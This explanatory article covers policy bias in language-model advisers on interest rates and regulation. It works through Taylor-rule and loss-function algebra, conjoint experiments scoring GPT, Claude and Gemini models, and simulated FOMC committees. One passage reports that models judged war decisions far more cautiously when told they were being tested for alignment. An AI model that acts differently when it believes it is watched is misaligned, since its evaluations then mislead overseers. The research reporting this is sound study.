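# Policy bias in AI advisers on interest rates and regulation

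## What goes into a policy recommendation and what counts as bias

Policy bias in an AI adviser is a consistent lean in a language model's advice on public policy, such as towards lower interest rates or stricter regulation. Researchers look for it by asking a model to play a central bank governor, a minister or an economic expert, describing an economy or a proposed rule, and recording what it recommends. Interest rates suit this test because the answer is a single number that researchers can compare with decades of decisions by committees of human experts. Regulation suits it less well because proposals differ in kind and few laws set a target against which to judge a recommendation.

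Recommending a low interest rate is not in itself evidence of bias. An adviser may do so because she expects inflation to fall anyway, because she thinks a high rate would put many people out of work, or because she minds unemployment more than her colleagues do. The right response to her advice depends on her reason.

### What a central bank decides

A central bank sets the policy rate, the short-term interest rate that other borrowing costs in an economy tend to follow. In the United States, this is the federal funds rate, which the Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets by vote. Committees usually change the rate in steps of 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points). When the rate goes up, loans cost more, households and firms spend less, firms hire fewer people, and prices rise more slowly. A cut has the opposite effects. Much of the effect of a change arrives many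 months later, so a committee has to act on a forecast.

A central bank's mandate is the set of goals the law gives it. American law names maximum employment and stable prices side by side. The treaties of the European Union put price stability first and let the European Central Bank (ECB) support other aims only where they do not endanger it. In *Technology and the Future of Central Banking at the RBA*, a September 2025 speech, Reserve Bank of Australia governor Michele Bullock described her bank's aims as low and stable inflation and full employment. These laws emphasize price stability partly because of past experience with high inflation. Isabel Schnabel (2026), a member of the ECB's executive board, recalled in a speech in New York that many central banks of the 1960s and 1970s put growth and low unemployment first. Inflation rose sharply across countries, and central banks then had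 to tighten policy aggressively.

Hawkish policymakers lean toward higher rates to hold down inflation, and dovish ones lean toward lower rates to support employment. The labels describe a policymaker's position but not the reasoning behind it. In autumn 2026, after the Federal Reserve had already raised its rate once, John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, saw no urgency to raise it again. Adam Posen, a former member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, replied on the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast episode *Central Banks in a Bind* that the Fed was well behind on inflation, and he expected a rate 75 basis points higher by April. By November some US policymakers had floated a rise of 50 basis points in December, twice the usual step, according to the minutes covered in Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).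 Posen sounds more hawkish than Williams, but his complaint was that Williams wanted to wait for information the Fed already had. Two people who dislike unemployment equally could disagree about that.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage. At each step it makes "a probabilistic assessment of the next word", as *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, puts it. The software then draws a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the step. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. If a model that has read about some economy puts 60% on "hold" and 40% on "cut", at a temperature of 1 it will answer "hold"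 in about six runs out of ten. A temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which widens the split to 69 against 31; a temperature of 2 takes square roots instead and narrows it to 55 against 45. Near zero the answer is "hold" practically every time, and the answers no longer show that "cut" was a close second. Each answer is one random draw, so an experimenter has to ask the same question many times before a difference between two sets of answers means anything.

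### Forecast, belief and weights

A recommendation on the policy rate has three inputs: a forecast of inflation and employment, a belief about how changing the rate would affect them, and weights for how bad a miss on one is compared with a miss on the other.

The best-known shortcut from economic data to a rate is the Taylor rule, which the American economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

$$i = r^* + \pi + 0.5(\pi - 2) + 0.5y$$

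Here $i$ is the policy rate, $\pi$ is inflation and 2 is the inflation target, all in percent. The output gap, $y$, is how far production is above or below the level the economy can sustain, also in percent. The natural rate of interest, $r^*$, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate at which the amount people want to save equals the amount they want to invest. Inflation appears twice in the formula, so one extra point of inflation adds one and a half points to the policy rate. If the policy rate rose by less than inflation, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms as inflation rose.

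If $r^* = 1$, inflation is 3% and the output gap is −1, then inflation is a point too high and output is a point too low. The rule gives an interest rate of 1 + 3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 4.0%.

Suppose an adviser, Ruth, cares more about lost production and doubles the weight on the output gap from 0.5 to 1. She gets 3.5%. Her colleague Omar keeps Taylor's weights but forecasts inflation of 2.5%, so he gets 1 + 2.5 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 3.25%. Both recommendations look dovish next to the standard rule's 4.0%. If 3% is the right inflation forecast, correcting Omar's would bring him back to 4.0%, but Ruth already uses 3% and would stay at 3.5%.

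Their advice also diverges when conditions change. If production runs one point above the sustainable level and everything else stays the same, the standard rule gives 5.0%. Omar still recommends a lower rate, 4.25%. Ruth now recommends 5.5%, because her heavier weight on the output gap raises her rate in a boom and lowers it in a slump. Anyone who had tested her only on weak economies would have classified her as a dove.

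A low recommendation can also come from a low estimate of the natural rate, $r^*$, which nobody can observe directly. An adviser who puts it at 0.5 instead of 1 arrives at 3.5% in the original example, the same as Ruth's figure, with Taylor's weights and the same view of inflation. The value of $r^*$ is still disputed. In the speech *AI and monetary policy*, Philip Lane (2026), a member of the ECB's executive board, judged the net effect of the spread of AI on the natural rate uncertain. Sustained optimism about future incomes would raise investment, reduce saving and push the rate up, while fear of losing one's job to AI would make people save more and hold it down.

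The Taylor rule has no separate slot for what the adviser believes a rate change will do. To see that input on its own, one can start from a loss function, a formula that scores how bad an outcome is:

$$L = (\pi - \pi^*)^2 + \lambda(u - u^*)^2$$

The policymaker tries to keep the loss, $L$, small. Inflation is $\pi$ and its target is $\pi^*$. Unemployment is $u$, and $u^*$ is the unemployment rate the economy can sustain without inflation rising. The weight $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much unemployment counts relative to inflation. At $\lambda = 1$ a point of excess unemployment is as bad as a point of excess inflation, and at $\lambda = 0$ unemployment does not count. Because the misses are squared, a two-point miss is four times as bad as a one-point miss.

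Suppose an adviser expects that, with the policy rate left alone, inflation will end up $g$ points above target and unemployment $h$ points above $u^*$. She believes that each point added to the rate takes $a$ points off inflation and adds $b$ points to unemployment. Raising the rate by $x$ points then produces a loss of $(g - ax)^2 + \lambda(h + bx)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the change that makes the loss smallest:

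$$x = \frac{ag - \lambda bh}{a^2 + \lambda b^2}$$

In the formula, $g$ and $h$ represent the forecast, $a$ and $b$ the belief about policy, and $\lambda$ the weight. With invented but ordinary numbers and a third colleague, Lena, the formula gives the following advice.

| Adviser | $g$ | $h$ | $a$ | $b$ | $\lambda$ | Advised change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | up 50 basis points |
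| Omar, who expects less inflation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | none |
| Lena, who thinks rate rises cost more jobs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Ruth, who minds unemployment more | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | none |

Omar, Lena and Ruth all say "hold", so their answers alone don't show how they differ. If they are wrong, Omar needs a better forecast and Lena needs evidence on how past rate rises affected employment. Ruth has made no factual mistake. The weight she gives different outcomes is unacceptable only if the mandate calls for a different one, in which case someone has to tell her. To find out whether an adviser resembles Ruth, a researcher has to keep the forecast the same and vary the outcomes, as Maxim Chupilkin did with language models.

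The same algebra implies that the weights can't be read directly from the coefficients of a Taylor rule, because a strong response to unemployment can reflect a high $\lambda$ or a belief about $a$ and $b$. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and colleagues (2025) note in *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* that economists still often classify central banks as hawkish or dovish by such coefficients, particularly the long-run response of the interest rate to inflation. Their method begins with a loss function much like the one above, but with the output gap in place of unemployment and an added penalty for abrupt changes in the interest rate. They then let the central bank attend more or less to bad outcomes than to average ones, and find the degree of caution that best fits the rate the Fed chose in each quarter from 1954 to 2025. The Fed often appears more dovish than simple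 Taylor rules would suggest, with some hawkish periods. This kind of caution belongs with the weights because it also concerns how much a bad outcome matters.

In most public arguments about rates, people mix these inputs without saying so. The debate over the AI boom is an example. Officials around Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, expect AI to raise productivity and so make room for rate cuts, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *“央行的央行”警告：AI正成为利率决策的干扰项* (2026). It also reported a warning from economists at the Bank for International Settlements that a central bank which overestimates the productivity gain will set rates too low. In Australia, where the policy rate was 4.35% in August 2026, the assistant governor Chris Kent drew the opposite conclusion from Warsh's camp. He said spending on data centres was adding to demand, so rates had to be higher than otherwise, at least in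 the short run, the Shepparton News reported. The two sides disagree about how fast AI raises supply and how fast it raises demand, so Warsh's camp would still sound dovish and Kent hawkish even if everyone agreed on $\lambda$.

### The same inputs in regulation

An adviser on a proposed regulation needs estimates of the harm it would prevent and of its cost, and a weight for each. For example, a hypothetical factory safety rule would cost 80 million dollars a year and reduce worker deaths from 20 a year to 10. An adviser who values each prevented death at 10 million dollars puts the annual benefit at 100 million and supports the rule.

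Advisers can oppose the rule for different reasons. One might expect only 12 deaths a year without the rule and think it would prevent half of them, which gives a benefit of 60 million dollars. Another might accept the estimate of 20 deaths but think the rule would prevent only three in ten, which gives the same benefit. A third might agree that the rule would save ten lives but expect it to cost 120 million. A fourth might accept all the original estimates but value each prevented death at 7 million. Someone who saw only their votes would count all four as opponents of regulation.

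Costs and benefits are harder to weigh in regulation than in monetary policy, partly because they tend to fall on different people. Factory owners and their customers pay for a safety rule, and the workers gain from it. Two advisers can agree on the total costs and benefits and still disagree about the rule because one counts a dollar taken from a small firm as a greater loss than a dollar taken from a large one.

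### Three meanings of bias

A policy tilt is a consistent difference, in one direction, between a model's recommendations and some benchmark. An inflation forecast that is half a point too low is an error, which becomes a tilt if it recurs year after year. The benchmark matters as much as consistency, and people who call a model biased may be comparing it with the mandate, the choices of human experts, or what turned out to be true.

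A model that forecasts well and gives unemployment the same weight as inflation would depart from the law if it advised the ECB, whose mandate ranks price stability first. The same model would be within the Federal Reserve's mandate, because American law includes both goals without specifying their relative weight. The Fed's mandate therefore rules out an adviser who ignores unemployment altogether, but it does not determine whether the relative weight $\lambda$ should be 0.5 or 2.

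Agreement with experts is different from agreement with the facts. In 2021, most Fed policymakers expected the rise in inflation to pass by itself and kept the policy rate near zero, but inflation kept climbing. A model that had given the same advice for the same reason would have matched the experts and served the mandate as well as it could on its forecast, but it would have been wrong about the economy. A model tested today can make the opposite recommendation, a rate rise for the spring of 2021. It would disagree with the experts and look far-sighted, but it may be answering from memory of what happened instead of from the data it was given, a problem researchers call leakage.

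Another problem with using human experts as a benchmark is that they have leanings of their own. If Montes-Rojas and colleagues are right that the Fed is often more dovish than simple Taylor rules, a model that copied the FOMC perfectly would show no tilt relative to the committee but a dovish tilt relative to the rule. Both results would be correct, so a finding of bias means little until the researcher names the benchmark.

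Only some of the inputs can be checked against later events. Events show whether a forecast was too low and, with more difficulty, whether a rate rise eliminated as many jobs as an adviser said it would. They cannot show that a weight, such as Ruth's $\lambda$ of 2, was false. A study that scores recommendations against later outcomes therefore tests forecasts and beliefs, and provides little evidence about the weights.

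### How central banks use AI now

Central banks use AI widely in the work that leads up to a decision. The BIS's *Data science in central banking* (2026) reports that they are exploring or using generative AI for tasks including economic and monetary analysis, statistics, bank supervision and payments oversight. In a survey of 31 central banks, most economics departments had added machine learning or other AI to their traditional forecasting models, which still dominate, according to Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*. Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* says respondents to the same survey rated AI's effect on their work at three out of five on average, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024.

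Bullock described a chatbot that Australia's central bank was testing, which answers staff questions from nearly 20,000 of the bank's own analytical documents and summarises their contents. Another tool searches the notes of more than 22,000 conversations with businesses over 25 years and turns them into indicators, such as scores for how firms feel about prices or wages. Adding those indicators to the bank's machine-learning estimates of current wage growth made the estimates more accurate than those from a traditional model. Bullock also said that "we are not using AI to formulate or set monetary policy".

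No central bank has since announced that it lets AI set its policy rate, although the writer Sebastian Mallaby called for an "algorithmic Fed" in the *New York Times* in November 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) welcomed the proposal in *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve*. Central banks are also wary of using AI when they invest. OMFIF, a think tank that surveys how public institutions manage their assets, reported in *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025) that central banks keep AI away from decisions with financial, reputational or political consequences.

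Preparing a decision and making one are less separate than such statements suggest. Mustacchi (2026) argues in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* that a system which shapes the evidence can shape the reasoning that follows, citing the ECB's use of machine learning to forecast inflation and estimate inflation risk in real time. Under the Taylor rule, an inflation forecast that is half a percentage point too low reduces the recommended rate by three quarters of a point, even if only the human committee members vote and each uses their own judgment.

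## Measuring which outcomes a model cares about

A researcher can use a conjoint experiment to measure how much an adviser cares about different outcomes. The researcher tells the adviser what a proposal will do to inflation, employment and other outcomes, asks whether she would adopt it, then changes one outcome and asks again. If her answer changes, she probably cares about that outcome. Political scientists adopted the method from market research, where firms used it to find out which features of a product buyers value. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) used it to question language models about five economic policies.

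### How a conjoint experiment works

If asked whether they care about jobs, prices or the environment, most people will say yes to all three. A conjoint experiment instead has them score whole packages that mix good and bad outcomes. The researcher then uses the scores to work out how much each outcome influenced them.

The smallest useful version has two outcomes at two levels each, which makes four vignettes (short invented scenarios). Say an adviser gives them these invented scores out of 100:

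| | Low inflation | High inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Low unemployment | 80 | 70 |
| High unemployment | 60 | 46 |

High unemployment lowers the score by 20 points when inflation is low and 24 when it is high, an average of 22. High inflation lowers it by 10 points when unemployment is low and 14 when it is high, an average of 12. Statisticians call each of these averages an average marginal component effect, meaning the change in the score when one feature switches level, averaged over every combination of the other features. The averages don't show that high unemployment lowers this adviser's scores slightly more when inflation is also high.

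Getting these numbers requires all four vignettes. In real economies, high unemployment often comes with low inflation, and low unemployment with high inflation. A researcher who used only those two cases would compare scores of 60 and 70 and find the first 10 points worse. That difference is the 22 points for unemployment minus the 12 for inflation, but the researcher couldn't distinguish this from 50 minus 40, or 10 minus 0. A full factorial design avoids this problem by including every combination of levels. Half the vignettes with high unemployment then have high inflation, as do half of those with low unemployment, so inflation can't explain any of the difference between the two groups' average scores.

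Seven outcomes at two levels each make 2⁷ = 128 vignettes. These form 64 pairs that differ only in unemployment, and the effect of unemployment is the average difference within those pairs. The same vignettes form a different set of 64 pairs for inflation. A linear regression estimates all seven effects at once and, because the design is balanced, gives the same results as averaging over pairs.

This tidy design produces some odd vignettes. One describes an economy with faster growth, high unemployment, 2% inflation, falling pollution and a banking system under strain. The average weights that economy as heavily as a plausible one, so it can misstate how an adviser would react to the few combinations likely to arise in practice.

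### What GPT-4o mini weighed

Chupilkin published the first version of the paper in July 2025, and all the experimental figures here come from that version. The main model was GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that newer ones have replaced. It played a finance minister considering a fiscal stimulus, a central bank governor, a trade minister considering lower tariffs, a finance minister considering tax reform, and a minister considering regulatory reform.

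The monetary prompt begins "You are the central bank governor of Country X" and says that a committee will vote on "a proposed interest-rate decision". In the regulation prompt, the cabinet is about to decide on "a wide-ranging regulatory-reform package" that "revises labour, product-market, and environmental rules". Each prompt then gives staff projections of seven outcomes over the next two years and asks for a number from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). The model is also told that it is answering an academic survey and should return a single integer with no explanation.

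Chupilkin used five scenarios with 128 vignettes each and ran each of the 640 vignettes 100 times at a temperature of 1, which produced 64,000 answers. The table shows how many points the score changes when each outcome moves from its low level to its high one. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Low level | High level | Monetary | Regulation | All five scenarios |
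|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.5 points above baseline | 2 points above baseline | −0.5 | +5.5 | +2.9 |
| Inequality | Gini down 2 points | Gini up 2 points | −14.0 | −16.3 | −14.3 |
| Environmental harm | emissions and pollution fall | emissions and pollution rise | −15.9 | −15.9 | −14.5 |
| Public debt | below 60% of GDP | 90% of GDP | −9.6 | −8.3 | −9.0 |
| Inflation | near 2% | 5% | −12.9 | −5.7 | −7.1 |
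| Unemployment | near 5% | higher | −17.5 | −14.9 | −15.9 |
| Bank stress | system stays stable | stress becomes likelier | −18.1 | −10.5 | −12.7 |

The effects are nearly additive. If they were exactly additive, the best possible vignette would average 99.6 across the five scenarios and the worst 23.2. GPT-4o mini gave them average scores of 99.3 and 25.9. The regression accounts for more than 80% of the variation in the scores, so averaging loses less information here than it could have.

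When GPT-4o mini played a central bank governor, it reacted most to bank stress and unemployment, and the difference between those two was within the margin of error. Unemployment lowered the score by 4.6 points more than inflation did, a difference more than three times its standard error. Growth had no detectable effect. Inflation lowered the score more than twice as much as in any other scenario, so the role did change the model's responses. The model still took off more points for pollution than for 5% inflation, and about as many for inequality as for inflation. A real governor who voted this way would have to explain those priorities, but the prompt gave Country X no mandate, so GPT-4o mini had no legal goal to depart from.

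In the regulation scenario, inequality subtracted the most points (16.3), followed closely by environmental harm and unemployment. Growth added 5.5 points, its largest effect in any of the five scenarios.

### The same package in front of five models

To test whether the pattern was specific to GPT-4o mini, Chupilkin gave the fiscal-stimulus vignettes to four more models and collected 12,800 answers from each. The last column below divides the unemployment effect by the inflation effect.

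| Model | Average score | Cost of high unemployment | Cost of high inflation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 61.1 | 17.5 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 36.1 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64.3 | 12.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.6 | 41.7 | 2.4 | unclear |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.6 | 22.6 | 11.9 | 1.9 |

Unemployment had the largest effect in all five models. Chupilkin called the results remarkably consistent, but the size of the effect ranged from 12 points to 42. A projection of high unemployment lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score from about 69 to about 28, or from a fairly clear yes to a fairly clear no. Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from about 70 to 58.

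Part of that variation reflects how much of the 0–100 scale each model used. Haiku's scores bunched together and GPT-4o's spread out, so Haiku's effects tend to look smaller for every outcome. Dividing one effect by another removes this difference and changes the ranking. Haiku had the smallest unemployment effect of the five, yet it gave unemployment seven times the weight of inflation. Gemini weighted the two most evenly. Sonnet's ratio means little because its inflation effect is too small to distinguish from zero. All five models ranked unemployment first, but the weight they gave it relative to inflation differed by a factor of more than three. A central bank would want to know how an adviser makes that trade-off.

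### Why growth moved up the list

Chupilkin revised *Left Leaning Models* in December 2025, and the new abstract describes a different ranking. Most models strongly prefer high growth, low unemployment and low inequality to low inflation and low public debt. In July, growth had ranked last among the seven outcomes. The abstract also reports tests that varied the size of the projected changes. The models responded to the numbers in intuitive ways but showed loss aversion, reacting more to a loss than to a gain of the same size.

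The abstract gives no reason for the change in the growth result, but the levels used in the July vignettes may explain it. Growth was either 0.5 or 2 points above the baseline forecast, so even the low level was good news, and the two levels were only 1.5 points apart. The pooled effect of 2.9 is therefore about 2 score points for each point of growth. If that rate held from two points below the baseline to two points above it, growth would be worth about 7.8 points, more than inflation. Loss aversion would raise that figure further, since part of the range is a loss. Including a slowdown in the vignettes could therefore have raised growth's ranking without any change in the model. The choice of models may also have contributed, since the growth effect in the July fiscal scenario was 6.3 points for GPT-4o and 2.2 for GPT-4o mini.

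The same difficulty affects every comparison between rows of the July table. The inequality projections range from a two-point fall in the Gini coefficient to a two-point rise, and a change of that size within two years would be remarkable in most countries. The inflation projections range from 2% to 5%, and many countries saw a larger jump in 2021 and 2022. Someone who cared equally about ordinary changes in both would still react more to the inequality projection because it is more extreme. GPT-4o mini reacts more to inequality than to inflation at these levels, but other levels could reverse that result.

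### From coefficients to λ

With an assumption about unemployment levels, the monetary coefficients can be turned into λ, the weight on unemployment in the loss function. Assume that the score falls in proportion to the loss, that the inflation target is 2%, and that the economy can sustain unemployment of 5%. Going from 2% inflation to 5% then adds 3² = 9 to the loss and costs 12.9 points. If high unemployment is $d$ points above 5%, it adds $\lambda d^2$ to the loss and costs 17.5 points. Dividing one by the other gives

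$$\lambda = \frac{17.5}{12.9} \times \frac{9}{d^2}$$

The answer depends heavily on $d$:

| Assumed high unemployment | $d$ | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2 | 3.0 |
| 8% | 3 | 1.4 |
| 9% | 4 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 |

At 8%, where the two gaps are the same size, GPT-4o mini looks moderately dovish. At 10%, the same scores imply that it gives unemployment half as much weight as inflation. Random variation in the answers matters far less and would leave λ between about 1.1 and 1.6 at 8%.

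The estimate also depends on the sustainable rate of unemployment, which the prompt didn't specify. If the model assumed 4% instead of 5%, the low unemployment level would already be one percentage point too high, and the estimate at 8% would drop from 1.4 to 0.8.

GPT-4o mini's λ also differs between roles. The same calculation with the fiscal-stimulus coefficients, again at 8%, gives 3.0, more than twice the figure for the central bank governor. Anyone reporting λ for a language model should therefore state which role the model was playing.

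### Weights without a stance

The revised abstract opens with the questions of whether AI would cut interest rates and whether it would deregulate. The July prompts don't test either one, because the monetary prompt doesn't specify whether the proposed decision is a rise or a cut, and the regulation prompt doesn't specify whether the reform tightens or loosens rules. A score of 80 therefore means only that the model rated the projected outcomes favorably.

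The weights affect the choice between a rise and a cut only once somebody supplies the projections. In one hypothetical projection, a rise would leave inflation near 2% and unemployment high, while a cut would leave unemployment low and inflation at 5%. By the monetary coefficients, the rise loses 17.5 points and the cut 12.9, so GPT-4o mini should prefer the cut by about 5 points. If the staff add that cheap credit would make bank stress more likely, the same weights give the cut a total loss of 31 points, and the rise wins by more than 13.

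The same applies to regulation. Suppose that loosening a set of rules would raise growth and lower unemployment but increase pollution. Under the regulation coefficients, the gains add 20.4 points and the pollution subtracts 15.9, so the minister should favour the change. If the looser rules would also raise inequality, that subtracts another 16.3 points and the minister should oppose it. A model that gives advice without a staff forecast has to make these projections itself, and a bias in its beliefs about the effects of deregulation could easily affect its advice more than the weights that Chupilkin measured.

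Supplying the staff's projections doesn't entirely remove the influence of a model's beliefs, because the projections cover only two years. A model told that bank stress has become more likely may expect a crisis in the third year and mass unemployment after it. Some of the 18 points for bank stress would then reflect a dislike of unemployment and a belief that bank stress leads to it.

Every prompt told the model that it was taking part in a survey, which may also have affected the answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) ran a conjoint experiment on 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models played a national leader deciding whether to start a war, and half the prompts opened with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence cut the average willingness to start a war from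 20.7 to 7.3 on a 0–100 scale. It also changed the weights, as the probability of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12 with it. The survey cue, "You are answering an academic survey", is milder, and Chupilkin's experiment was about war rather than interest rates. But all 64,000 economic prompts contained the survey cue, so the July experiment didn't measure the weights without it.

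Those prompts also all forbade explanations. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score international policies with and without a short justification. Asking for a justification lowered DeepSeek Chat's average score by 33 points for policies described as having Russian support, and by about 10 points for the same policies with American support. Chupilkin concluded that such estimates depend on how the question is asked and are not stable attributes of the model. The same caution applies to the economic weights. A central bank that uses a model as an adviser will nearly always ask for reasons, which the July prompts forbade.

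### How people trade inflation against unemployment

Chupilkin did not give the vignettes to human respondents, so the experiment has no human benchmark of its own. But economists have spent decades estimating how people weigh inflation against unemployment.

In *Preferences over Inflation and Unemployment*, Di Tella, MacCulloch and Oswald (2000) measured how much people care about inflation and unemployment without asking them about either. They used surveys from 1975 to 1991 in which 264,710 people in twelve European countries rated their satisfaction with their lives from 1 to 4. They first removed the part of each answer associated with personal circumstances such as age, income and having a job. Then they averaged the remainder for each country and year and compared those averages with the country's inflation and unemployment rates.

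An extra point of inflation was associated with a fall of 0.014 in average life satisfaction, and an extra point of unemployment with a fall of 0.020. The unemployment figure understates the total harm because the adjustment for personal circumstances removed the effect on the people who lost their jobs. Each of them loses 0.33, and in the calculation they make up 1% of the population, which adds 0.0033 to the average fall. The total, 0.0233, is about 1.7 times 0.014, so one more point of unemployment did as much harm to well-being as about 1.7 more points of inflation.

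That ratio is not very firm. It comes from a regression that allows each country its own trend over time, and the same calculation without those trends gives 2.6. *The happiness tradeoff between unemployment and inflation* (Blanchflower, Bell and colleagues, 2014) used more than 1.2 million European responses and a period that included the Great Recession, and found that a one-point rise in unemployment lowered well-being more than five times as much as a one-point rise in inflation. The direction of the difference is better established than its size. *Is Business Cycle Volatility Costly?* (Wolfers, 2003) also found that unemployment lowers well-being more than inflation does. *The Poor and the Rich* (Hofstetter and Rosas, 2020) found the same in Europe and, much more strongly, in Latin America. In both regions, the poor gave unemployment more weight relative to inflation than the rich did.

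Economists who derive the weights from theory can end up giving inflation more weight than unemployment. Blanchflower and colleagues cite a calculation by Michael Woodford, who put the weight on the output gap at only about 0.1 relative to inflation. By a common rule of thumb, a point of unemployment goes with about two points of lost output. Squaring the two and multiplying by Woodford's 0.1 gives a λ of about 0.4. The calculation includes the waste from firms changing their prices at different times, but leaves out how people feel about losing a job. Blanchflower and colleagues conclude that central banks' weights may well differ from the ones the public would prefer.

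Whether GPT-4o mini gives unemployment a high or low weight as a governor depends on which of these estimates we compare it with. Every value of λ in the table above is higher than Woodford's 0.4, so the model is dovish by that standard. The happiness researchers count each point equally instead of squaring it. Calculated their way, the model's ratio is 2.0 if high unemployment means 7% and falls to 0.8 if it means 10%. That range includes the 1.7 estimated by Di Tella and colleagues and is far below the five estimated by Blanchflower and colleagues. By the standard of the European public, then, GPT-4o mini gives unemployment an ordinary or rather low weight.

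The comparison is loose because life satisfaction measures how people feel under certain conditions, while a vote on a policy is a judgment about what to do. Di Tella and colleagues point out that standard models allow no lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, so their ratio is mainly useful for deciding how quickly to bring inflation down. A central banker could accept that unemployment hurts more and still resist inflation firmly, believing that tolerating it now leads to more unemployment later.

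A better test would put the same vignettes to people and to models, since the method suits both. *People's understanding of inflation* (Binetti, Nuzzi and Stantcheva, 2024) surveyed how people see inflation's causes, consequences and trade-offs, and included a conjoint experiment on inflation and unemployment. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a model on a different subject. It showed GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life each would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. It is therefore plausible that models learn from what people write how much weight people ordinarily give to different outcomes, although choosing a life for oneself is very different from setting an interest rate for a country.

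### Is "left-leaning" the right name?

Chupilkin justifies the title by arguing that the models put jobs, equality and the environment ahead of inflation and debt, which "some may call a left of center orientation". The preference for low unemployment over low inflation is weak evidence of such an orientation, since the average European in the happiness studies shares it. Stantcheva (2024), however, found that attitudes to inflation are strongly polarised by party and income, and that people rank inflation high among economic and social problems. To call a model left-leaning on this point, a researcher would need to show that its trade-off is closer to that of left-wing respondents than right-wing ones, and the July experiment includes neither group.

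The weights on inequality and the environment fit the name better. Concern about both is more typical of left-wing parties, and both outcomes had large effects in every scenario, even when the model was playing a central banker. They also match what researchers find when they ask models directly about policies. According to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), several openly available models, including versions of OLMo 3, favoured a larger welfare state and stronger environmental protection and opposed liberal economic policy. These answers are evidence of a stance, which the conjoint experiment doesn't provide, but they come from different models.

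Other parts of the July results fit the political label badly. Bank stress had the largest effect in the monetary scenario, and fear of a banking crisis isn't partisan. The low weight on growth, which would suit a caricature of the left, disappeared after the revision. Public debt, a traditional worry of the right, lowered scores more than inflation did in four of the five scenarios. The particular weights are also more useful than the label to anyone considering such a model for interest rate decisions. Whichever party would approve, a governor who marks down a rate decision by 16 points because of pollution is a problem for a central bank whose law doesn't mention the environment.

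## Simulated committees that vote on interest rates

Chupilkin's monetary prompt did not specify whether the proposed decision was to raise or cut rates. Other researchers have language models choose the rate. They assign the roles of FOMC members to several copies of a model, have them hold a meeting, and compare the outcome with the real committee's decision. The most thorough of these experiments is in Kazinnik and Sinclair's *FOMC In Silico* (2026), last revised in July 2026.

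### From profile to vote

Each simulated meeting has twelve agents, one for each voting member. All run on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have replaced. Each agent receives a data sheet with the latest figures on growth, prices, jobs and financial markets. It also gets the last FOMC statement, a news summary, its member's recent speeches, and a survey of conditions in the Fed's twelve districts. A language model writes the survey by using web searches to update the Beige Book, the Fed's regular report on regional conditions.

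Each agent then gets a persona prompt that describes a committee member's career, way of speaking, typical worries and policy leaning. The prompt for Kevin Warsh describes an inflation hawk who "argues that current conditions warrant rate cuts". Another program classifies each member's speeches as hawkish, dovish or dependent on the data, gives the newest ones the most weight, and adds the result to the profile.

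Each agent first names a rate in private and states its confidence, $c$, between 0 and 1. The simulation treats this opinion as a bell curve centered on the named rate, with a standard deviation in basis points of

$$\sigma = 25 \times \frac{1-c}{c}$$

An agent's belief about the right rate has a standard deviation of 25 basis points at 50% confidence and 4.4 at 85%. Each argument from a colleague counts as noisy evidence about that rate, and an unsure agent moves further towards it than a confident one. If an argument points to a rate 25 basis points higher, with a standard deviation of 25, the agent at 50% moves 12.5 basis points and the agent at 85% moves less than 1 basis point. In the runs for April 2026, every member's average confidence was between 80% and 85%, so by this arithmetic their colleagues' arguments would have moved them little.

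The chair opens the meeting by describing the main dilemma without naming a rate. In the first round the members discuss only the economy, and junior members speak first so that senior ones don't anchor them. In the second round they state the rates they favor. The chair proposes one rate, asks who is uncomfortable with it, and may revise it before the vote. If a majority votes against the proposal, the committee adopts the median of its members' preferred rates. Kazinnik and Sinclair set the threshold for dissent so that a typical simulated committee dissents about as often as the real one, in roughly 4% to 8% of votes. A realistic dissent rate in an ordinary meeting is therefore not evidence that the simulation works.

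A second track starts from the same private opinions but skips the conversation. It uses a Bayesian voting model adapted from the economists Alessandro Riboni and Francisco Ruge-Murcia, in which the chair proposes the median opinion and each member accepts any proposal close enough to her own. The model repeats the vote 10,000 times with small random changes to the members' views. Any difference between the two tracks' results comes from the discussion and the way it turns opinions into a decision.

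### One meeting in July 2025

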